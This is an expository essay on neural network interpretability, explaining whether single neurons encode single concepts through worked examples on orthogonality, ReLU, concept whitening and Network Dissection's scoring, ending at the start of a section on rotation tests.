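# Orthogonal Concepts and Single Neurons: Whether One Neuron Encodes One Concept, and What Network Dissection Found

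## Neurons, directions and the question

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, also called units, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers, but nobody assigns a meaning to any particular neuron. So when a trained network can tell dogs from cats, it is an open question where its activations encode the difference.

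In the simplest arrangement, each concept would have its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog snout. Some neurons in the models they had studied behaved like this, though such neurons seemed rare in large language models. A network could instead store a concept in a combination of neurons, none of which represents the concept by itself. If every concept has its own neuron, a researcher can catalogue what a network has learned by examining its neurons one at a time. Network dissection takes this approach, labelling each neuron with the visual concept it matches best. If concepts are stored in combinations, the researcher must first find the right combinations among infinitely many.

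### Activations as points and arrows

Take a layer with m neurons. For one input, its activations form a list of m numbers, h = (h_1, ..., h_m). The same list also gives the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. This is the layer's activation space. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so nobody can picture the space, but lengths and angles work in it as they do on paper. (In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a neuron means one filter. It has a value at every image position, so each position has its own h.)

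Each neuron is one axis of this space. In the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) writes neuron i as the vector e_i, which has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Moving along e_i raises the activation of neuron i and doesn't change the others. But the space has many more directions than axes. With three neurons, for example, moving along (0.6, 0, 0.8) raises the first and third activations and leaves the second unchanged. A concept direction is the direction in which a layer's activations move when a concept is present, and it can in principle be any direction in the space.

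Suppose the layer stores d concepts. Write w_i for the direction of concept i and f_i for how strongly concept i is present in the input. The activations are then the sum

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + ... + f_d w_d.

Finding f_i may take a lot of computation, since it is hard to decide whether a photograph contains a dog. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the last step, from the strengths to h, is this simple weighted sum. Even that step is an assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists evidence for the hypothesis and a fair number of counterexamples, and concludes that it is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. Where it fails badly, a concept has no single direction, so it makes little sense to ask whether the concept's direction lies along a neuron.

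### Reading a concept with the dot product

To recover a concept from h, we take the dot product w·h, multiplying the matching entries of w and h and adding up the results. If w has length 1, w·h measures how far h extends along w. It is zero when w and h are orthogonal, or at right angles.

Consider three neurons and three concepts, each lying on its own axis: dog = (1, 0, 0), grass = (0, 1, 0) and snow = (0, 0, 1). A photograph shows a dog (strength 3) on grass (strength 2), with no snow. The activations are

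h = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 2, 0).

The dot product of the dog direction with h is 1×3 + 0×2 + 0×0 = 3, which is the strength of "dog". The grass direction gives 2 and the snow direction 0. With axis-aligned directions like these, the dot product is just one neuron's activation.

In general, if all directions have length 1, the reading for concept j is

w_j·h = f_j + (the sum of f_i (w_i·w_j) over every other concept i).

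The sum in brackets is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other concepts. If w_j is orthogonal to every other direction, each term in the sum is zero and the reading is exact. But suppose the snow direction is tilted to (0.6, 0, 0.8), which still has length 1. The same photograph contains no snow, so its activations are still (3, 2, 0), but the snow reading is now 0.6×3 + 0×2 + 0.8×0 = 1.8, all of it from the dog.

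Snow can still be recovered despite this interference. The vector (0, 0, 1.25) gives a reading that is unaffected by dogs and grass and has the right strength when snow is present, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A concept's own direction can serve as its reader only if it is orthogonal to the others, but another vector may still work if it isn't. Every concept has such a corrected reader as long as no concept direction is a combination of the others. This condition must fail once there are more concepts than neurons.

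Dot products matter here because a neuron in the next layer typically computes one. It takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, which is a dot product, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues call a concept stored along a direction "linearly accessible" because the next layer can pick it out in a single step. Researchers use the same operation when they train a linear probe, a small classifier that learns a vector r such that r·h predicts whether a concept is present.

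### One neuron per concept, or a pattern over many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described both arrangements in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each entity has one computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. A single-neuron code is the strict form of local representation, in which each concept has one neuron and that neuron responds to nothing else. In the notation above, every w_i lies along a different e_k. The first version of the dog, grass and snow example is a single-neuron code. The tilted version is not, because snow activates two neurons and the first neuron responds to both dogs and snow.

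That first neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. A neuron can be polysemantic because the concept directions do not line up with the axes, or because of superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons.

A well-trained network may not keep interference as low as it can. Hinton and colleagues observed that orthogonal patterns prevent interference but also remove automatic generalisation. Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a simple version, a later neuron for "likes onions" reads the layer with a weight vector v, and learning the new fact adds a small multiple of the chimpanzee direction to v. The reading for gorillas then rises by that multiple times the dot product of the chimpanzee and gorilla directions. If the two directions overlap,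 the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions, which is a sensible guess. If they are orthogonal, the reading for gorillas doesn't change. The same overlap counts as interference between unrelated concepts and as generalisation between related ones, so a network has some reason to keep chimpanzees and gorillas at less than a right angle.

Whether a layer has a single-neuron code also depends on which concepts one asks about. The informal note *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses examples that the neuroscientist Thorpe devised in 1989. One code for coloured shapes gives each combination its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for blue squares. Another code gives each colour and each shape its own neuron, so a red circle activates two. This second code is a perfect single-neuron code for colours and shapes, but a distributed code for combinations such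 as red circles. Olah also sets aside a kind of distributed code he calls trivial, which is a local code that has been rotated. The rotation preserves all the angles between concepts but moves them off the neurons' axes.

### The grandmother cell

Neuroscientists have long argued over the same choice in brains. According to Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Konorski first predicted single neurons that respond to complex things such as faces, and Jerry Lettvin coined the name "grandmother cell" in 1969. The most famous evidence came from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, who recorded from electrodes in the medial temporal lobes of eight epilepsy patients. Of 993 recorded units (343 single neurons and 650 signals that mixed several), 132 responded to at least one picture,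 and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. One neuron fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and for no other picture among the 87 shown, not even those of her with Brad Pitt. Quian Quiroga and colleagues still did not conclude that one neuron codes for one percept, because eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects, and because finding an effective picture so quickly in short sessions suggested that each cell might respond to others. Their caution seems justified, since a later review, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

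An artificial neuron may also respond to inputs nobody tested, although researchers can run far more inputs through a network and can switch a neuron off at will. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such cells in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used medical diagnosis codes as the concepts and scored each neuron's selectivity from 0 to 1, where 1 means that its entire measured association is with one concept. A neuron that scored 1 could still respond to concepts they did not test. Most neurons were not selective for any diagnosis code. The highest score was 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no true grandmother cell.

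### Four claims in one sentence

A sentence like "this network has a dog neuron" can run together four different claims:

1. Some fixed dot product recovers the concept from the layer's activations.
2. The concept's direction is orthogonal to the directions of the other concepts.
3. The concept's direction lies on one neuron's axis.
4. The network uses that neuron, so that changing its activation changes what the network does about the concept.

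Each of the nine cases below tests one or more of these claims. They come apart more easily than one might expect.

Readability is the weakest requirement. In the code with one neuron for every pair of colour and shape, a probe for "red" can predict redness perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. Yet Olah argues that this code should not count as having a "red" feature, since its features are the pairs. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a probe by itself establishes only a correlation between activations and a concept, and that an intervention is needed to show that the network's computation depends on what the probe found.

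Orthogonality is a stronger requirement, and a space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Bau notes that in practice, vectors that seem to represent independent features are often not orthogonal. This is partly because orthogonality depends on how one measures angles. He discusses work by Park, Choe and Veitch, who replace the ordinary dot product for a language model with one that corrects for correlations among its output vectors. They argue that concepts that can vary independently become orthogonal under the corrected product, though Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions behind their proofs. The ordinary dot product is the natural choice for studying single neurons because the neurons' own axes are orthogonal under it.

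Concepts can be perfectly orthogonal even if none of them lies on a neuron's axis. Finding one concept on an axis also doesn't guarantee that the set is orthogonal. In the tilted example, "dog" still lies on the first neuron's axis, but snow also raises that neuron's activation, so the neuron is no longer a reliable sign of dogs. Orthogonality is guaranteed only when every concept lies on a separate axis.

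Asking whether concepts align with neurons also makes sense only if the axes are special in some way. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. Applying an invertible transformation to every list, then undoing it in the weights that follow, can change every coordinate without changing the model's behaviour. Many layers do not allow this because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

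Elhage and colleagues offer their own list of four properties that activations may have, each stricter than the last: they decompose into separately understandable features, the features correspond to directions, the directions are free of superposition, and each direction coincides with a neuron. Their condition for being free of superposition is weaker than orthogonality, since it requires only that no direction be a combination of the others. The tilted snow direction meets this condition. All four properties concern geometry, and none covers how the network uses the directions.

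Whether the network uses a neuron needs a separate test, because a neuron can track a concept perfectly and still have almost no effect on later layers, for instance if all its outgoing weights are close to zero. Barez and colleagues include such a test in their standard for a neuron that corresponds to the concept "blue". The neuron must be active for the word "blue" and nearly silent otherwise, and manipulating it must push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Passing the causal half of that test does not establish the geometric half. If switching off one neuron makes a network worse at recognising dogs, it may be the dog neuron, or it may carry one part of a pattern spread over fifty neurons.

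## When orthogonal concepts can each have a neuron

A layer with m neurons can have a separate neuron for each of d concepts only if d is at most m. If it is, and the concept directions w_1, ..., w_d are orthonormal (each has length 1 and every pair is at right angles), then some rotation puts each direction on its own neuron's axis.

To build this rotation, add vectors w_(d+1), ..., w_m until there are m of them, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. This always works, because any set of fewer than m vectors leaves some direction orthogonal to all of them. Let Q be the matrix whose rows are these m vectors. Multiplying w_i by Q takes the dot product of w_i with every row, which gives 1 for row i and 0 for the rest. So Q w_i = e_i, the axis of neuron i, and for the whole layer

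Q h = f_1 e_1 + ... + f_d e_d = (f_1, ..., f_d, 0, ..., 0).

Q preserves all lengths and angles. (If Q includes a mirror reflection, swapping two of its rows removes it.) The concept directions must also be orthogonal for a rotation to give each concept its own neuron. The tilted snow direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), is about 53 degrees from the dog direction, and no rotation can change that to the 90 degrees between two neurons' axes.

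So a single-neuron code is possible, but nothing described so far makes the network use it. If the next layer applies a weight vector r to h, it gets r·h. A network that stored the rotated vector Qh and applied the weights Qr would get the same number. As long as no nonlinear function acts on h first, every rotation gives the same outputs and errors, and the common training penalty on the sum of squared weights is also the same. Training therefore doesn't favor a single-neuron code unless the training algorithm treats the neurons separately. With two neurons, only four of the infinitely many possible rotations align each concept with a single neuron.

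### Two concepts that share two neurons

Take two neurons and let dog be w_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and grass be w_2 = (-0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, and their dot product is -0.48 + 0.48 = 0. A photograph then produces the activations

h = (0.8 f_1 - 0.6 f_2, 0.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_2).

For a dog at strength 2 on grass at strength 1, h = (1, 2). The dog reading is 0.8×1 + 0.6×2 = 2 and the grass reading is -0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 1. Both are exact, as they would be for any other strengths.

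Yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Dogs raise both activations, while grass lowers the first and raises the second. Looking only at the first neuron could be misleading, because with a dog at strength 3 and grass at strength 4, its activation is 2.4 - 2.4 = 0, the same as for a blank photograph.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a rotation of 45 degrees. The paper defines superposition by the overlap between concept directions, so a rotated orthogonal code doesn't count, however many concepts each neuron responds to. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't show that the layer has too few dimensions to give each concept its own orthogonal direction.

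### Why a nonlinearity makes the axes matter

A common nonlinear function applied to each neuron is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative activations with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

A photograph with grass at strength 1 and no dog gives the two-neuron layer activations of (-0.6, 0.8), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.8). The grass reading falls from 1 to 0.8×0.8 = 0.64, and the dog reading rises from 0 to 0.6×0.8 = 0.48, although there is no dog. If grass lay on the second neuron's axis instead, the activations would be (0, 1) before and after ReLU, and both readings would stay exact. ReLU preserves the readings along axis-aligned directions as long as the strengths are never negative.

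A later layer can't always recover the information that ReLU removes. A photograph with a dog at strength 0.4 and grass at strength 0.7 gives (-0.1, 0.8) before ReLU and (0, 0.8) after it. The photograph with grass alone also gives (0, 0.8) after ReLU, so no later layer can tell the two apart. If each concept is always either absent or present at strength 1, the four possible photographs give four different activations after ReLU, and a later layer can still distinguish them.

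Rotating and then applying ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU and then rotating. The later weights therefore can no longer undo a rotation, so rotated versions of the layer are no longer interchangeable. This is why a function that acts on each neuron separately creates a privileged basis.

A privileged basis makes alignment matter, but aligning each concept with a neuron isn't the best choice for every task. Suppose the next layer has to detect whether a photograph contains exactly one of the two concepts, dogs and grass, each at strength 0 or 1. Two neurons can compute ReLU(f_1 - f_2) and ReLU(f_2 - f_1), which add up to 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. Both neurons mix the concepts before the nonlinearity. If each neuron received only one concept, the next layer could only add a function of dogs to a function of grass, and no such sum gives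 the right answer in all four cases. Whether trained networks favour their neurons' axes is therefore an empirical question, and one way to test it is to rotate a trained network's neurons.

### Directions without negative entries

There is one case in which orthogonality does force concepts apart. Suppose no concept direction has a negative entry. Write w_ik for the entry of w_i at neuron k. If concepts i and j are orthogonal, then

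w_i1 w_j1 + w_i2 w_j2 + ... + w_im w_jm = 0.

No term in this sum can be negative, so the terms can't cancel and each must be zero. At each neuron, at least one of the two concepts therefore has a zero entry. The same holds for every pair, so the concepts use disjoint sets of neurons, and no neuron responds to more than one concept. Each set contains at least one neuron, because a concept direction can't be zero everywhere. If there are m concepts and m neurons, each set must therefore contain exactly one neuron.

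When there are fewer concepts than neurons, a concept can still use several neurons. For example, the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal and non-negative. Every neuron is monosemantic with respect to these two concepts, but this is not a single-neuron code because the first concept uses two neurons.

After ReLU no activation is negative, so it may seem that every ReLU layer satisfies the condition. It does so only under further assumptions. The activations after ReLU must be the plain sum of f_i w_i, with no constant offset, and each concept must sometimes appear alone with positive strength. In that case h = f_i w_i for some input, and w_i can't have a negative entry because h has none. If any of these assumptions fails, the two-neuron code can escape the proof:

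- Add an offset of 0.6 to the first neuron. For strengths between 0 and 1 its activation, 0.6 + 0.8 f_1 - 0.6 f_2, never falls below zero. ReLU changes nothing, the next layer can subtract the offset, and both neurons still respond to both concepts.
- Suppose grass appears only in photographs of dogs, and never more strongly than the dog. Then 0.8 f_1 - 0.6 f_2 is never negative, even without an offset.
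- Additivity itself can fail. After ReLU, a dog alone gives (0.8, 0.6) and grass alone gives (0, 0.8), which add up to (0.8, 1.4). A dog and grass together give (0.2, 1.4).

The offset matters in practice because researchers often estimate a concept direction by taking the average activations with the concept present and subtracting the average activations with it absent. The result can have negative entries even if all activations are nonnegative.

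The proof also needs exact right angles. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and 1,000 concepts, and each concept activates 100 randomly chosen neurons equally. Two concepts share one neuron on average, so the average dot product of their directions is only 0.01. Most people would call that orthogonal, but each neuron responds to ten concepts on average. Small overlaps add up across many concepts, so near-orthogonality doesn't give even approximately monosemantic neurons.

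### What mixing costs

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, allow offsets but penalize them. They consider concepts, which they call task factors, that vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a range from -a to a. Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of these factors plus an offset, and it can't be negative. A layer's energy is the average of its summed squared activations. The total variance of the neurons must equal a fixed amount, so the layer can't reduce its energy to zero by setting every activation to zero. They prove that in the layers with the least energy, no neuron responds to more than one factor.

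A neuron with the same weights as the first neuron above illustrates the proof. The sum 0.8 f_1 - 0.6 f_2 can fall as low as -1.4a, because independent factors sometimes both take the values that minimize it. The neuron therefore needs an offset of 1.4a. A neuron with weight 1 on a single factor has the same variance but needs an offset of only a. A neuron's energy, meaning its average squared activation, is its variance plus the square of its average activation, so mixing the factors raises the offset's contribution from a² to 1.96a². The second neuron's energy rises by the same amount. For uniformly distributed factors, whose variance is a²/3, the rotated pair uses 72% more energy than the aligned pair.

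The orthogonality of the concept directions is a result of this theorem, not an assumption, because directions that share no neurons are at right angles. The theorem still allows a concept to have several neurons because, as Whittington and colleagues point out, four copies of a neuron, each at half the activity, use the same energy as the original.

In a second theorem, the layer receives only mixtures of the factors and must predict those mixtures perfectly. Here too, the non-negative codes that use the least energy separate the factors, and every factor appears in the layer. This version needs stronger assumptions, including that the mixing directions are orthogonal and that the size of the read-out weights is fixed. According to a correction, the published statement left out some of the necessary conditions, and the result fails without them.

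In simulations that go beyond the theorems, small linear networks trained on six independent factors developed a separate group of neurons for each factor, but only when the training loss penalised negative activations, activity and large weights together. Penalties that encourage sparsity (few active neurons) did not produce the separation, which suggests that ReLU's effect comes from non-negativity rather than from silencing neurons. In networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the data were linear mixtures, but only the later layers did when the inputs were cubed.

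Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for concepts in photographs. If dogs and grass tend to appear together, the values that would push a mixing neuron's activity lowest may never occur together, so mixing needs a smaller offset and adds less activity. Ordinary classifiers also usually train without an explicit penalty on activity. The theory gives a reason to expect some alignment in ReLU networks, but it doesn't predict how much.

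### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, designed a module that aligns concepts with neurons, so that the alignment doesn't have to arise on its own during training. The module replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that gives each neuron's activations a common average and spread.

The module first subtracts each neuron's average activation. It then whitens the layer, which means multiplying the activations by a matrix chosen so that every neuron has variance 1 and no two neurons are correlated. Rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened, so Chen, Bei and Rudin can choose a rotation that aligns each chosen concept with its own axis. They collect example images of each concept and search for the rotation that makes the examples of concept j activate axis j as strongly as possible on average. During training,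 the rest of the network learns its classification task while the rotation stays fixed, and after every 20 batches of images they adjust the rotation to improve the alignment.

They tested the module on networks that classify scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, in the Places365 collection. The concepts were objects such as "airplane", "bed" and "person", with example images cropped from another collection. They swapped the module into an already trained network and trained it for one more pass over the data. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet18, the largest drop among the four networks, and rising by 0.2 percentage points in two others. These runs used three concepts, but going from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

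In a late layer of ResNet18, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 with concept whitening, where 0 means a right angle. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained a standard network to classify the same concepts from its first few neurons, and the similarity stayed at about 0.74. So a network can learn to recognise concepts from particular neurons without making the concepts orthogonal.

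An axis's purity is how often an image of the right concept activates it more than an image of another concept does. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the late layer, the axes scored 0.99 for "airplane", 0.91 for "bed" and 0.97 for "person". In the second layer, they scored only 0.82, 0.69 and 0.76. The early "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, probably because two layers of processing can't recognise much more than that. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than the best single filter of a standard network.

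These scores measure only whether the right images rank highest, so an axis could score well and still respond weakly to many other things. The purity tests also trained only seven concepts at a time in a layer with 512 axes, so most neurons had no assigned meaning. The network has a neuron for each of a few chosen concepts, but not for everything the layer represents.

Alignment also didn't guarantee that the network used the concept. In a test on skin lesions, Chen and colleagues assigned one axis to "patient under 20" and another to "lesion at least 10 mm across". They then shuffled each axis's values among images and measured how much the network's errors grew. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than most, but the most important axis had no assigned concept. Judging by the images that activated it most, it seemed to respond to the borders of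 lesions.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation may be too strict, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" occur together. They suggest letting related concepts share a group of correlated neurons and requiring orthogonality only between groups.

### Orthogonal under which inner product?

Unlike a rotation, whitening stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it changes angles. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening as a choice of how to measure angles. The angle between two whitened vectors equals the angle between the original vectors under a different inner product.

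An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that lets one define lengths and angles. The most familiar is the dot product, but others have the form u^T M v, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. For the directions dog = (1, 0, 0), grass = (0, 1, 0) and snow = (0.6, 0, 0.8), take the matrix M with rows (1, 0, -0.75), (0, 1, 0) and (-0.75, 0, 2.125). The inner product of dog and snow becomes 1×0.6 - 0.75×0.8 = 0, and all three concepts are orthogonal. Multiplying M by the snow direction gives (0, 0, 1.25), the corrected reader for snow from the earlier example, so the new definition of orthogonality already includes that correction.

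A matrix like this exists for any set of directions in which none is a linear combination of the others, so we learn very little from the fact that concepts are orthogonal under some inner product. Choosing such a matrix also doesn't bring the concepts any closer to having their own neurons. Under this M, the axes of the first and third neurons have an inner product of -0.75, so they are no longer orthogonal.

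The choice of inner product also affects how neurons score. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) test whether candidate units stay distinguishable when up to K of them are active at once. To pass, any two units must overlap by less than 1/(2K - 1), or about 0.01 for K = 50. They measure overlap with an inner product derived from the network's activations, and neurons in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models score poorly. Under the ordinary dot product, any set of neurons would pass with zero overlap, because their axes are at right angles by definition.

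In some layers, there is no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) studies the last step of a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. The model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each word as a vector γ, and the word's probability depends on λ·γ. As with the word embeddings mentioned earlier, multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose leaves these dot products unchanged. The angles between word vectors can change but the predictions don't, and since training depends only on the predictions, it can't determine which angles are right.

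Park and colleagues therefore choose a causal inner product, meaning one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English/French and male/female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English/French and English/Russian are not. To find a causal inner product, they assume that a random vocabulary word's value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable concept. This gives a family of candidates, from which they take the simplest, with M equal to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using it is equivalent to whitening the word vectors. They say they have no principled reason to prefer it to the other candidates.

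They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as those about verbs or pairs of languages. The method also gave directions that could be used to change the model's output. Adding the male/female direction to λ made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but didn't change the relative likelihood of "King" and "king". Researchers still use the same inner product, for instance to compare concepts across languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026).

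But near-orthogonality under this inner product may be weak evidence. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeats the experiments of a follow-up paper that uses the same whitening. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", gave the same pattern, and so did untrained word vectors. Whitening pushes word vectors apart, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in 2,000 dimensions.

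I think this objection succeeds against the orthogonality result taken alone, since a fair test would require the result to beat that baseline. But it doesn't affect the argument that training leaves the angles undetermined, and it doesn't explain the intervention results. Some evidence also suggests that whitening helps find real structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that features learned from a model's word vectors had no coherent meaning unless the vectors were whitened first.

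Which properties are facts about the model depends on the layer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that if one can change a network's weights without changing what it computes, any quantity that changes with them describes the weights and not the model. Their main example is attention, where a language model compares a "query" vector for one word with "key" vectors for others. Only the dot products between queries and keys matter, so one can stretch all the queries along one direction and shrink all the keys along it to match. The angles among the queries therefore have no fixed value. By the same reasoning, one could put any set of independent concepts on separate axes there without affecting the model's behaviour, so it means little if a concept has its own neuron in such a layer.

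A ReLU layer allows far less freedom, but its neurons can still be rescaled. If we double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, because ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. Doing this to the first neuron of the two-neuron code changes the dog and grass directions to (1.6, 0.6) and (-1.2, 0.8), and the angle between them grows from 90 to about 126 degrees. If dog and grass each lie on a neuron's axis, the same change only makes one of the directions longer. So in a ReLU layer, whether a concept has its own neuron is a better-defined question than whether concepts spread over several neurons are orthogonal.

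## Rotating the neurons of AlexNet

Early evidence suggested that single neurons in a trained network are no more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that the images that most strongly activated a single unit in one of a network's higher layers usually had something in common. But the images that lay furthest along a random direction in the same layer's activation space, which mixes all the units, had just as much in common. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units.

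If that is right, a researcher who finds a "dog neuron" could have found something equally interpretable in almost any other direction. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this by rotating the neurons of a trained network and counting how many of the rotated units still matched a concept. They first needed a way to score units that didn't depend on someone's impression of a few images.

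### How network dissection labels a unit

The method needs images in which the location of each concept is already known. Bau and colleagues merged several collections into one called Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, while textures and scenes apply to an entire image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Every concept has at least 10 images, and the average ranges from 38 images for a scene to 59,250 for a colour.

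The procedure for a unit k in a convolutional layer is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid with one activation for each image position.
2. Find the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels, interpolating between grid points, and mark every pixel where the value reaches T_k. Call the marked region of image x M_k(x).
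4. For each concept c, compare M_k(x) with L_c(x), the region labelled as c. The unit's score is the intersection over union, IoU = (sum of |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)|) / (sum of |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|), where the bars count pixels and both sums run over images.
5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as c. Otherwise, a texture unit's score would fall when it responded to textures in images that nobody had labelled for texture.

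Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units detect. Ten dog detectors therefore add only one to the count.

The 0.5% threshold is deliberately strict. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, reports that looser thresholds gave more units generic labels such as colours. For example, one unit picked out paintings and another picked out horses, but both matched the colour brown best at looser thresholds. A label therefore describes only a unit's strongest activations. If each neuron encoded a single concept, a horse neuron could not also respond weakly to everything brown.

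Bau and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels of units in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. The network was trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and judged whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had described the same units, and the raters didn't know which were which.

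In conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human ones, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. Within conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels. People described one unit in the fourth layer as detecting windows, but the method labelled it "chequered".

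These percentages cover only the units for which raters had accepted a human description. In conv5 that was 194 of the 256 units, so people couldn't agree on a good description for about a quarter of the layer.

### What a score of 0.04 means

An IoU is lower than one might expect for a given amount of overlap. Suppose the marked region and the concept each cover an area A and share a fraction s of it. Their intersection is sA and their union is 2A - sA, so

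IoU = s / (2 - s), and therefore s = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

At the cut-off of 0.04, s = 0.08/1.04, or about 7.7%. The example units on Bau and colleagues' project page score from 0.058 to 0.293, which corresponds to overlaps of about 11% to 45%.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that these numbers are too low to support the claim that units represent concepts. He notes that Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose a cut-off of 0.04. Even in ResNet, the type of network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, and "airplane" matches up to 37.

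A unit can match a concept well and still score low, because the two regions may differ in size. The unit's marked region covers about 0.5% of all pixels, whatever the concept. If a concept covers 5% of them, a unit scores only 0.5/5 = 0.1 even if all its marked pixels lie on the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't reach the 0.04 cut-off. (These figures are approximate, because the sums leave out some images and a unit may be more active in the rest.) A region that covers a random 0.5% of the pixels has an expected score of at most about 0.005 for any concept, so the cut-off is at least eight times what chance would give for one concept, although the best of 1,197 chance matches would score somewhat higher.

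Units can also score low because of gaps in Broden's labels. Zhou and colleagues mention units that detect something with no label, such as the corner of a room, or something more specific than a label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. So the share of units below the cut-off includes some with a clear meaning.

But a unit can also pass the cut-off while responding to many other things. If a unit's marked region is divided equally among n concepts, each with the same total area as the marked region, its score for each concept is (1/n) / (2 - 1/n) = 1/(2n - 1). With two concepts the score is 0.33, and with twelve it is 0.043, which still passes. A unit could respond equally to a dozen unrelated things and count as a detector for one of them. Milder cases occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues show one unit in a GoogLeNet network that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds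 to white ellipsoids and jets.

Freiesleben's objection therefore counts against the claim that AlexNet or ResNet has a single-neuron code. A detector need not be monosemantic, and if 37 units detect airplanes, "airplane" doesn't have a neuron of its own. Some of the 37 may specialise, since Zhou and colleagues found that detectors for the same object can respond to different appearances of it. The objection is less effective against the weaker claim that individual units match concepts better than one would expect. Testing that claim requires comparing the neurons with other directions in the same layer, scored in the same way. The exact cut-off matters less in such comparisons. Bau and colleagues report that changing it changed the number of detectors in every network but left the networks in the same order.

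Freiesleben also objects that a match doesn't show that the network uses the unit, which one can only find out by switching units off.

### The rotation test

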